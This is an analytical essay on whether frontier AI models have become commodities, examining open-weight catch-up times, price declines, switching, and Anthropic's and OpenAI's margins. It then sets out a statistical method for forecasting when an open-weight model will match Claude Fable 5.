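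On 7 May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a conference that AI models had already become commodities. He wrote that their developers had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*). In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could do all the hard work on a model and still be "one copy away from that being commoditized" (*Satya Nadella*).

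Others expected a leader to pull away. In a June 2024 essay on the future of AI, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "far more divergence ahead" between companies, between countries and between open and closed models. His reason was that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. A month later Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Meta's Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

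"Commodity" combines four claims that can be tested separately:

1. Rivals reach similar capability.
2. The price of a given capability falls.
3. Buyers switch freely between models.
4. Leaders lose pricing power, which is the ability to charge well above running costs without losing their customers.

The first two can be true while the last is false. If rivals need seven months to match each model, a leader can charge a premium for seven months and then sell something better.

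### How close did rivals get?

Rivals usually matched a frontier model only after the leaders had released a better one. The median catch-up time for open-weight models on the ECI is 7.1 months, and no open-weight model has led the index. Sernau expected faster progress. The memo describes open-source developers doing things "in weeks, not months", but they took 16 months to match GPT-4.

The model that matched it was also much larger than the kind Sernau had in mind. Sernau argued that giant models were slowing Google down, and recommended small ones that anyone could adapt cheaply. One example in the memo was Koala, a model with 13 billion parameters that cost $100 to train. More than half the time, users either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. But Meta, one of the world's largest companies, needed 405 billion parameters to pass GPT-4, and the small Phi-4 followed almost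 five months later. Koala's result was a poor guide because users' everyday questions are easy enough that a weak model can look almost as good as a strong one.

Marcus was right about the number of competitors, though his prediction was, if anything, too low. In 2024, seven companies released at least eleven models that scored above GPT-4 on the ECI.

Zuckerberg's prediction failed. Llama 4 Maverick was far from the lead in 2025, and Meta's first frontier model came in October 2026, from its newer Muse family. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described an American market increasingly dominated by companies with closed models.

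Aschenbrenner's prediction that closed models would pull ahead of open ones looked wrong at first. A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t*, quotes it and replies that the gap seemed to be closing. The investor Tomasz Tunguz shows that the best open and closed models stayed close on the Arena leaderboard for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1. Closed models then moved clearly ahead in 2026. The ECI also gives the prediction some support, because the best open-weight model trailed the leader by about one point in July 2024 and by an average of 8 in early 2026. Aschenbrenner's prediction that companies would diverge has been less accurate, since many more developers now have a model within 100 Arena points of the leader.

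### How fast do prices fall?

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores examined, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. A task that cost $10 would cost $1.11 a year later at the slowest rate, 25 cents at the 40-fold rate and about one cent at the fastest. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

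Prices fall much more slowly for a type of product than for a fixed score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These are falls of 47% and 36% a year, whereas a 40-fold fall is 97.5%. The figures are compatible because developers keep replacing the models in each price range with better ones. A customer who always buys the current mid-range model saves about a third a year and gets a stronger model each time. To get the 40-fold saving, the customer would have to stay at the old level of capability and keep looking for the cheapest model that reaches it.

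The second claim is therefore true, but it is weak evidence for the fourth, because OpenAI made its large cut to GPT-4's price months before any rival matched GPT-4 on the ECI.

### Can buyers switch?

The best evidence on switching comes from a congressional investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published the results on 20 November. The investigation found that low cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were attracting American companies to these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

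Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of its Qwen models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, and they pay only to adapt and run the models. In this part of the market, the price has therefore already fallen to the running cost, as the definition of commoditisation requires.

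Changing models still takes work. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, almost as long as open-weight developers typically need to match a new frontier model. But this is one company's estimate for one model, and a company that uses 25 families of models clearly doesn't find it hard to adopt new ones.

The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars. Buyers who could switch freely between all models would not become dependent in this way. But the committees found no American open-weight model with the same price and performance, so buyers could still depend on Chinese models as a group. The investigation doesn't show how common this is, because it covers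 three companies known to use Chinese models. Spending figures don't fully show it either, because they leave out models that companies download for free.

Other evidence also suggests that switching between models is often easy. Nadella mentions a setting in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that automatically chooses a model for each task, and usage on OpenRouter has spread across many more developers since early 2025.

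However, buyers can switch easily without seeing models as interchangeable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to the quality of its models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If that is right, some customers switched or held back their spending because they saw the models as different, whereas in a commodity market they would have switched only for a lower price.

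### Have the leaders lost pricing power?

The most direct measure of pricing power is the gross margin on running models. This is the share of revenue left after a developer pays for the computing that answers customers' requests. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin well below 40% at the start of 2025 and above 60% by the end of the year. At a margin of 40% the price is 1.7 times the running cost, and at 60% it is 2.5 times. In a commodity market this ratio would fall towards 1. Anthropic's ratio rose in a year when Google and OpenAI had strong competing models and Chinese developers released many open-weight ones.

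Anthropic still seemed to have pricing power in May 2026, when The Information published *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. Its results for the following months are harder to interpret. The Anthropic figures in the table come from Nolan and from Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The OpenAI figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

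| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | – | – |

Revenue alone can't show pricing power, because oil companies also earn billions from a commodity. Anthropic's operating loss also doesn't show that rivals forced it to sell below cost. The company mainly blamed computing capacity rented at short notice and high prices. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

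Anthropic's filing does show some pressure on prices. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts made third-quarter revenue about $600 million, or 3.4%, lower than it would have been at second-quarter prices. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donations and payments in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan attributes this largely to the expensive computing capacity. But if customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the margin would have been about 18%, so the cuts may have mattered too. This calculation probably exaggerates their effect, because lower prices encourage customers to use more and the new versions may be cheaper to run.

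Sacra, a company that analyses private businesses, calculates that Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times its computing costs. The ratio also depends on the price of rented capacity, so the fall could reflect weaker pricing power, higher costs or both. Sacra also reports that about 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Such customers usually have the resources to test cheaper models, so their spending is better evidence of a real premium than casual users' habits would be.

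OpenAI's position looks weaker. Its revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter, and Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes both companies as increasingly locked into a price war with Chinese competitors. OpenAI's losses also include the cost of developing new models, so they don't show whether it charges more for its current models than they cost to run.

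### Why new models can keep a premium

The evidence so far fits a pattern in which a new level of capability is scarce at first but common a few months later. The first company to reach it can charge a premium until others match it, and by then that company has a better model to sell.

The record of releases supports this. Between March 2023 and June 2026, a new model raised the ECI frontier every 2.3 months on average. Catching up typically takes about seven months, so about three frontier models should be unmatched at any given time, and three were on 1 September 2026.

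A small advantage can justify a much higher price when failures are expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) recommends comparing models by their cost per completed task:

cost per completed task = cost of the tokens for one attempt × expected number of attempts

Suppose a closed model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.10 and succeeds half the time. A completed task then costs $1.11 with the closed model and $0.20 with the open-weight one. But if an employee must also spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $12.22 and $20.20. The closed model is then much cheaper, although its tokens cost ten times as much. On an easy task that both models always complete, the open-weight model is cheaper again, at $10.10 against $11. This may be why Airbnb can use an open-weight model for support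 summaries while many companies pay Anthropic's prices for programming.

If the account is right, a single company should be able to sell both cheap and expensive models. PitchBook's comparison of American list prices in July 2026 shows OpenAI doing this. Its GPT-5.6 Luna is at the cheap end, which PitchBook calls the "commodity floor", with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Its GPT-5.6 Sol is at the expensive end with two Claude models, where the highest prices are $30 and $50 per million output tokens.

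The average price customers pay should also fall much more slowly than the price of a fixed capability, because customers keep moving to newer models. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it 3.4% of revenue in one quarter. Even at the slowest rate Epoch AI measured, the price of a fixed capability falls by 42% a quarter. The two figures come from different years, but that can't explain such a large difference.

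An old level of capability can become a commodity even if the list prices of old models never change. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, for example, still cost far more than DeepSeek V4-Pro after V4-Pro matched it on short hacking tasks. A forecaster who tracked the prices of old closed models would conclude that nothing had been commoditised.

The account also has weaknesses. OpenAI led the ECI until 9 June 2026, but in the second quarter Anthropic's revenue more than doubled and overtook OpenAI's. That would be surprising if the premium simply went to the most capable model. The premium seems to depend on skill at the work customers pay most for, especially programming, and a general index measures this skill only roughly.

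Competition between the leaders is harder to reconcile with this account. Rivals with closed models sometimes match a new model within weeks, which should leave little time to charge a premium. A shortage of computing capacity could explain why margins rose anyway. All-In Predictions notes that shortages at Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, pushed customers to its rivals, and Anthropic was still paying extra for capacity in late 2026. When every supplier is short of capacity, even a commodity can sell for far more than it costs to run. If the shortage is the main reason for the high margins, they should shrink as new data centres open, even if the leaders stay just as far ahead.

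A high price for a new model doesn't always mean a high margin, because part of the price covers the cost of running the model. Epoch AI explains that a newly trained reasoning model can need a lot of computing power to solve the hardest tasks, and that the cost of the same capability then falls quickly.

The third quarter of 2026 tested the account, because Kimi K3 arrived in July and OpenAI's models were improving. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, as it would predict. But growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted anyway, and Williams raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Sacra's estimates don't yet show this. They put annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, a rise of 23% in about three months.

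### Scoring the predictions

The table scores each prediction on the evidence up to early December 2026. A dash means the forecaster made no clear claim on that point.

| Prediction | Rivals reach similar capability | Price of a given capability falls | Buyers switch freely | Leaders lose pricing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023 | right, but much later | right | right for older levels | wrong so far |
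| Marcus, March 2024 | right | right | – | too vague |
| Palihapitiya, about May 2024 | too vague | – | – | too early |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | predicted the opposite; undecided | – | – | – |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | predicted a lead for Llama; wrong | – | – | – |
| Calacanis, early 2025 | too early | – | – | wrong so far |
| Evans, May 2025 | partly right | right | partly right | wrong for programming |
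| Nadella, November 2025 | right so far | – | too hedged | too hedged |

Marcus's list is the easiest to score because it covered a single year. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus called it "pretty much right on the money". That is fair for his predictions about competition and prices. Profits were also modest in 2024, and Anthropic did not report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2026. But a company with pricing power can still have low profits if it is spending heavily on its next model. His prediction of "very little moat" can't be scored without a measure, such as gross margin or change in market share.

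Marcus's forecasts for 2025 were less accurate. He expected some European systems to catch up with those of the United States and China, but France's Mistral AI fell further behind. He also thought the valuations of major AI companies could begin to fall that year. According to All-In Predictions, Anthropic's valuation instead rose from about $61.5 billion in March to $183 billion in September.

These valuations also contradict Calacanis's claim that language models were already worth nothing. He began with the more defensible idea that a language model loses its value faster than any other asset, which he credited to the investor Gavin Baker. A model that loses most of its value within a year can still earn billions first. All-In Predictions rated his longer-term claim inconclusive in November 2025 because it covered the next several years, and it is still too early to score.

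Palihapitiya's prediction has no date, and whether it came true depends on where the model ends and the software around it begins. Dylan Patel estimated that four coding assistants were each earning between $700 million and about $1 billion a year in autumn 2025. Revenue from two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could count for or against the prediction, because these companies sell the model and the software together.

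Evans made two exceptions that turned out to be large. He wrote that AI developers lacked products that fit a market "outside of coding and marketing", and coding has since become a huge business. His other exception was access to capital. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, the need for capital protects them from new competitors, and prices may stay above running costs.

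Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to refute. He gave no measure of divergence and no deadline. His essay also complained that the leading companies treated security as an afterthought, so if their secrets leaked, or rivals trained on their models' outputs, he could blame that for a narrow gap.

Nadella hedged his forecast so much that almost any outcome would fit it. He said that "the argument can be made both ways", and that a model far ahead of all the others would take the whole market. He also had a commercial interest in the question, since Microsoft hosts many companies' models and sells software built on them. One checkable part of his forecast, that a fairly capable open-source model would always be available, has held so far.

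## How should the next catch-up be forecast?

A forecaster can turn the record of past catch-ups into a probability for the next one. Before any calculation, it is worth checking whether the event has already happened. The rest takes seven steps:

1. Write down the event: who must match which model, on which measure, by what date.
2. Decide whether the target is fixed or moving.
3. Choose the past cases that resemble it most.
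4. For a fixed target, estimate what share of those cases was still unmatched after each length of time, including the cases that nobody has matched yet.
5. Calculate the chance of a match in the time that remains, given the time that has already passed.
6. Adjust for reasons to expect this case to go faster or slower than past ones.
7. Make the forecast less confident, because the cases are few and depend on one another.

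For a moving target, the past cases are usually yes-or-no outcomes, so a simpler formula replaces steps 4 and 5.

### Writing the question

A forecast of when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, depends on whether the target is a fixed score or Fable 5's latest score. In July scaling01 gave Fable 5 an ECI of 160. By September Epoch AI had re-estimated it at about 162.5, and the best open-weight model with a score, Kimi K3, stood at 157.3. Open-weight developers therefore had to gain 2.7 points to reach an ECI of at least 160, or 5.2 to match Fable 5's updated score. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot AI's models gain 13.8 points a year. At that rate, reaching the first target would take 2.3 months of progress after K3, and reaching the second would take 4.5.

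Epoch AI keeps revising its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart gives it 166. The index's statistical method has changed too. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) describes a version that estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. A forecasting question is therefore safer if it compares two models in the same table and specifies the date on which to check it.

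The question also needs a rule for what counts as the release date. Franzen's (2026) *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* reports that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but promised the weights for 4 November. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed the model as proprietary. Epoch AI can also take months to score a new model, so the question should count any model released before the deadline, even if Epoch AI scores it later.

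### From past cases to a probability

Let S(t) be the share of frontier models that open-weight developers have not yet matched t months after release. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to the 18 frontier models in the catalogue gives these values:

| Months since release | Share still unmatched, S(t) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 10 to 16 | 7% |

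A new frontier model thus has a 42% chance of an open-weight match within six months, 78% within eight and 93% within a year. For a model that has already been out for some time, the chance changes:

chance of a match within k more months, given none by month t = 1 − S(t + k) / S(t)

Out of 100 frontier models, 58 would still be unmatched after six months and 22 after eight, so followers would match 36 of those 58 (62%) in the two months between.

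Among models that have gone six months without a match, half are matched by month 7.6, so the median remaining wait is 1.6 months. Subtracting six months from the overall median catch-up time of 7.1 months gives only 1.1 months, which is too short because the overall median includes models that followers matched within six months.

These percentages are imprecise. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to estimate the error of a Kaplan–Meier curve, is

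standard error of S = S × √( sum of d / (n(n − d)) )

where the sum runs over every date on which a match occurred, d is the number of models matched then, and n is the number still under observation just before. For the 50% at seven months, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so a 90% interval runs from about 30% to 71%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the cases as independent. After ten months the curve depends on GPT-4 alone.

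### Yes-or-no events and overlapping cases

If an event happened in s of n past cases, the Laplace estimate of its chance in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the ordinary frequency after adding one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No. It follows from treating every possible rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. An event that never happened in four cases gets a chance of 1/6, or 17%, instead of zero. The two imaginary cases hardly change the result when there are hundreds of real ones.

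The estimate assumes that each case adds new information. Open-weight developers matched ten of eleven frontier models within a year, which gives 11/13, or 85%. But only six releases produced those ten matches. Counting each release once, with GPT-4 as the single failure, gives 7/9, or 78%.

A bigger problem is that the periods overlap. The same company led the ECI at the start and end of 16 out of 30 twelve-month periods, which gives an estimate of 17/32, or 53%. But a period that begins in March shares eleven months with one that begins in April, and only three periods fit without overlapping. At the end of March, the leaders from 2023 to 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the lead changed hands in all three periods. At the end of May, OpenAI led in all four years. The estimate from three periods is therefore 20% if they start in March and 80% if they start in May. The 53%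 estimate is a reasonable compromise, but the amount of evidence behind it is closer to three cases than 30.

### Has an open-weight model already matched Fable 5?

By Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro has already caught up with Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, where it is level with Fable 5.1 and so ahead of Fable 5. Its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5, which gives a catch-up time of 4.9 months. If the question had specified the Progress Index, it would already be resolved.

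EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days as the time K3.1 Pro took to reach a closed American model's level. This confuses the two measures of delay. The 93 days are K3.1 Pro's backward lag on 3 December, which includes 29 days when anyone could already download the model. If K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1, the catch-up took 64 days, and that is the figure to add to a list of catch-up times.

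It is less clear whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Fable 5 on the ECI, because Epoch AI does not seem to have published a score for K3.1 Pro. If the model improved on K3 at Moonshot AI's usual pace, it would score about 161, slightly below Fable 5. But a comparison of the two indexes puts it slightly ahead. On the day Moonshot AI released K3's weights, K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index and 144 days behind on the ECI. Adding that 49-day difference to K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag on the Progress Index gives an estimated ECI lag of 113 days. K3.1 Pro would then match the frontier as it stood 113 days before its weights were released, when Fable 5 had already been out for five weeks. The evidence is weak and conflicting, so an even chance that K3.1 Pro has caught up with Fable 5 on the ECI seems fair.

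### When will one match it on the ECI?

If K3.1 Pro fell short of Fable 5, the typical catch-up time of seven to nine months, counted from 9 June 2026, would point to a match between early January and early March 2027. It could take longer, as it did with GPT-4. Chinese developers took 14 months to come within a point of GPT-4, and open-weight developers took 16 months to pass it. The same delays for Fable 5 would end in August or October 2027.

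On 5 December, Fable 5 had been out for 179 days. Eight earlier frontier models were still unmatched at that age and were matched later. GPT-5.4 Pro was also unmatched at that age, but it is excluded from the calculation after 180 days. The table shows how many of the eight had been matched by the age Fable 5 will reach on each date.

| Match by | Past cases matched by that age | Kaplan–Meier | Laplace estimate | With an even chance for K3.1 Pro |
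|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 1 of 8 | 13% | 20% | 60% |
| 31 January 2027 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 28 February 2027 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| 31 March 2027 | 7 of 8 | 88% | 80% | 90% |

The Laplace column applies step 7, which makes the forecast less confident. The last column adds the possibility that K3.1 Pro has already succeeded, so its March figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 90%. The Laplace column may still be too confident, because the eight cases come from only five follower releases. Counting releases instead of cases would lower its March figure from 80% to 71%.

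The choice of past cases affects the forecast about as much. Open-weight developers took 8.2 months on average to match the four best-known models since late 2024, and 6.0 months to match the five others. Fable 5 resembles both groups, because it is famous but raised the frontier by only 0.8 points. The slower average gives a forecast of mid-February 2027, and the faster one gives 10 December 2026. Using all 18 cases avoids choosing a group after seeing its forecast.

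Forecasters can do step 6 by stretching the curve. If followers now need c times as long as they used to, S(t/c) replaces S(t) in the formula. With c = 1.2, the Kaplan–Meier chance of a match by 31 March drops from 88% to 69%. A shortage of computing power could slow followers this much. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But this imbalance also existed during many past catch-ups, so the curve already includes part of its effect. Followers can also now learn from public models much stronger than Fable 5, which could speed them up. Because these factors work in opposite directions, c = 1 is a sensible starting point.

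### The trend-line forecast for Mythos Preview

Another method extends the follower's trend until it reaches the target's score. In July 2026 scaling01 used it to forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, close to Fable 5's, and fitted lines to the Chinese models' scores.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% band | Time after Mythos Preview |
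|---|---|---|---|
| All leading Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 months |
| Moonshot AI only | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |
| Z.ai only | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |

The lines for single companies reach the target about ten weeks earlier than the combined line. This may be partly a selection effect, since Moonshot AI and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, and forecasts based on the winners of the past two years tend to be too optimistic. But only one developer has to reach the target, so the combined line's date may be too late.

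The bands are also too narrow. They fix Mythos Preview's score at 161, although scaling01's interval for it is 158 to 166. At Moonshot AI's pace, a score of 158 would move the crossing to early October 2026, and a score of 166 to early May 2027. A line can also cross the target between two releases, in which case the developer can't match the score until it releases its next model.

A forecast from catch-up times depends on the target's release date, while a forecast from a trend line depends only on the target's score. The median catch-up time of 7.1 months therefore gives 10 November 2026 for Mythos Preview and 12 January 2027 for Fable 5, even though the two models are about equally strong. For Fable 5, the conditional median from past cases gives 26 January 2027, which is somewhat reassuring because it falls between the trend-line dates for single companies and the trend-line date for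 all Chinese models.

K3.1 Pro will test this projection. If Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 161 or more, a Chinese developer reached the target on 23 October, more than two months before the band for the combined line begins. If the score is lower, the projection could still turn out right. A Progress Index score is not a substitute, because followers have usually looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' indexes than on the ECI.

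### Will an open-weight model hold first place?

The score an open-weight model needs to rank first on the ECI on 30 June 2027 depends on what other models score by then. Between March 2023 and September 2026, the index had ten periods with a single company in the lead, and an open-weight model led in none of them. The Laplace estimate of the chance that one will lead is therefore 1/12, or 8%. Counting the 42 month-ends instead would give 1/44, or 2%, but neighbouring month-ends usually have the same leader, so they are far from 42 independent cases.

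The current gap is a good reason to forecast less than 8%. As Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, two closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the ECI in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174. If open-weight models gain 13.8 points a year from K3's score, they will reach about 170.5 by the end of June, which is 3.5 points short even if no closed developer releases anything better for more than seven months. If the frontier instead rises from 174 at its recent pace of 14 points a year, it will reach about 183, and open-weight models will be about 12 points behind.

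The chance that an open-weight model will take the lead on the ECI is about 2%, which allows for an exceptional jump or for a leading developer publishing the weights of its best model. The chance that an open-weight model will have matched Fable 5 on the same index by the same date is at least 90%.

Using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index could raise the 2% forecast, perhaps to 5%. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models passing American ones on that index in late 2027, with Moonshot AI overtaking Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the lines for the two countries never crossed. But even on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 models in October, and EconoTimes reported in December that it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

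A question about first place on *any* leaderboard is much easier to satisfy. If each of m leaderboards independently has a chance p of an open-weight leader, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With ten leaderboards at 10% each, this is 65%. Real leaderboards tend to move together, which lowers the figure. But K3's results are already an example of how such a question could resolve Yes. In addition to leading WebDev Arena, K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July.

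### What happens if the tests are private?

The 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. The ECI's median catch-up time of 7.1 months is about halfway between the two ranges. To forecast a match on private benchmarks alone, one could therefore multiply the times on the curve by roughly 1.3, which is the midpoint of the private range, nine months, divided by 7.1.

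| Match by | ECI (Kaplan–Meier) | Private tests (c = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 13% | 8% |
| 31 January 2027 | 50% | 25% |
| 28 February 2027 | 75% | 34% |
| 31 March 2027 | 88% | 53% |

These figures again assume that K3.1 Pro has not matched Fable 5. It is also less likely to have done so on private tests. If the chance that it already has is 25% instead of 50%, the overall forecast for 31 March falls from about 90% to 65% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.53), and the median date moves back by weeks.

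The moving target also becomes harder to reach when the index changes. K3.1 Pro's gap to the best closed model quadrupled in October, when Artificial Analysis switched to an index with more private questions.

The factor of 1.3 is a rough average, and followers do well on some private tests. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 was behind only Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office assignments. If the forecasting question names one private benchmark, the follower's record in the skill it tests matters more than whether the test questions are secret.

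### Are forecasters too slow?

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, but that may not justify moving every catch-up forecast to an earlier date. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have been quite accurate.

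Some of the misses were large:

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (survey of AI researchers) | about 2054 | 2026 |

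Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if equal gains in percentage points were equally hard. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same rate of progress would take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

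Other groups did better. Epoch AI checked a survey about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, while the result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was also about right. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and they expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. As in the older tournament that Prieto analysed, they mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the size of the errors varied a lot.

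When the target is fixed, this kind of error makes the predicted date too late. Suppose a follower is 5.2 points behind Fable 5 and a forecaster expects it to gain 7 points a year. The forecaster would predict a match in 8.9 months. If the follower actually gains 14 points a year, it will match Fable 5 in 4.5 months.

When the target is moving, an equal error about both developers' progress cancels out. If the leader and the follower each gain 14 points a year instead of the expected 7, a follower that starts 12 points behind is still 12 points behind a year later, so a forecaster who underestimated AI progress would still be right about who leads. The lag in months has followed roughly the same pattern. Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled in 2024, while its estimates of open-weight models' average lag went from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so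 followers must have sped up too.

A forecast based on past catch-up times needs little correction for forecasters' tendency to underestimate the speed of progress, because it uses how long followers took. Forecasts based on judgement or on an old trend do need that correction. If a prediction market gives a fixed target a 60% chance, the true probability may be a few percentage points higher, particularly if traders seem to be relying on the pace of progress before 2024.

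The same adjustment could easily move a forecast of first place in the wrong direction. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Forecasters who expected too little progress in November 2026 therefore also expected followers to be closer to the lead than they were.
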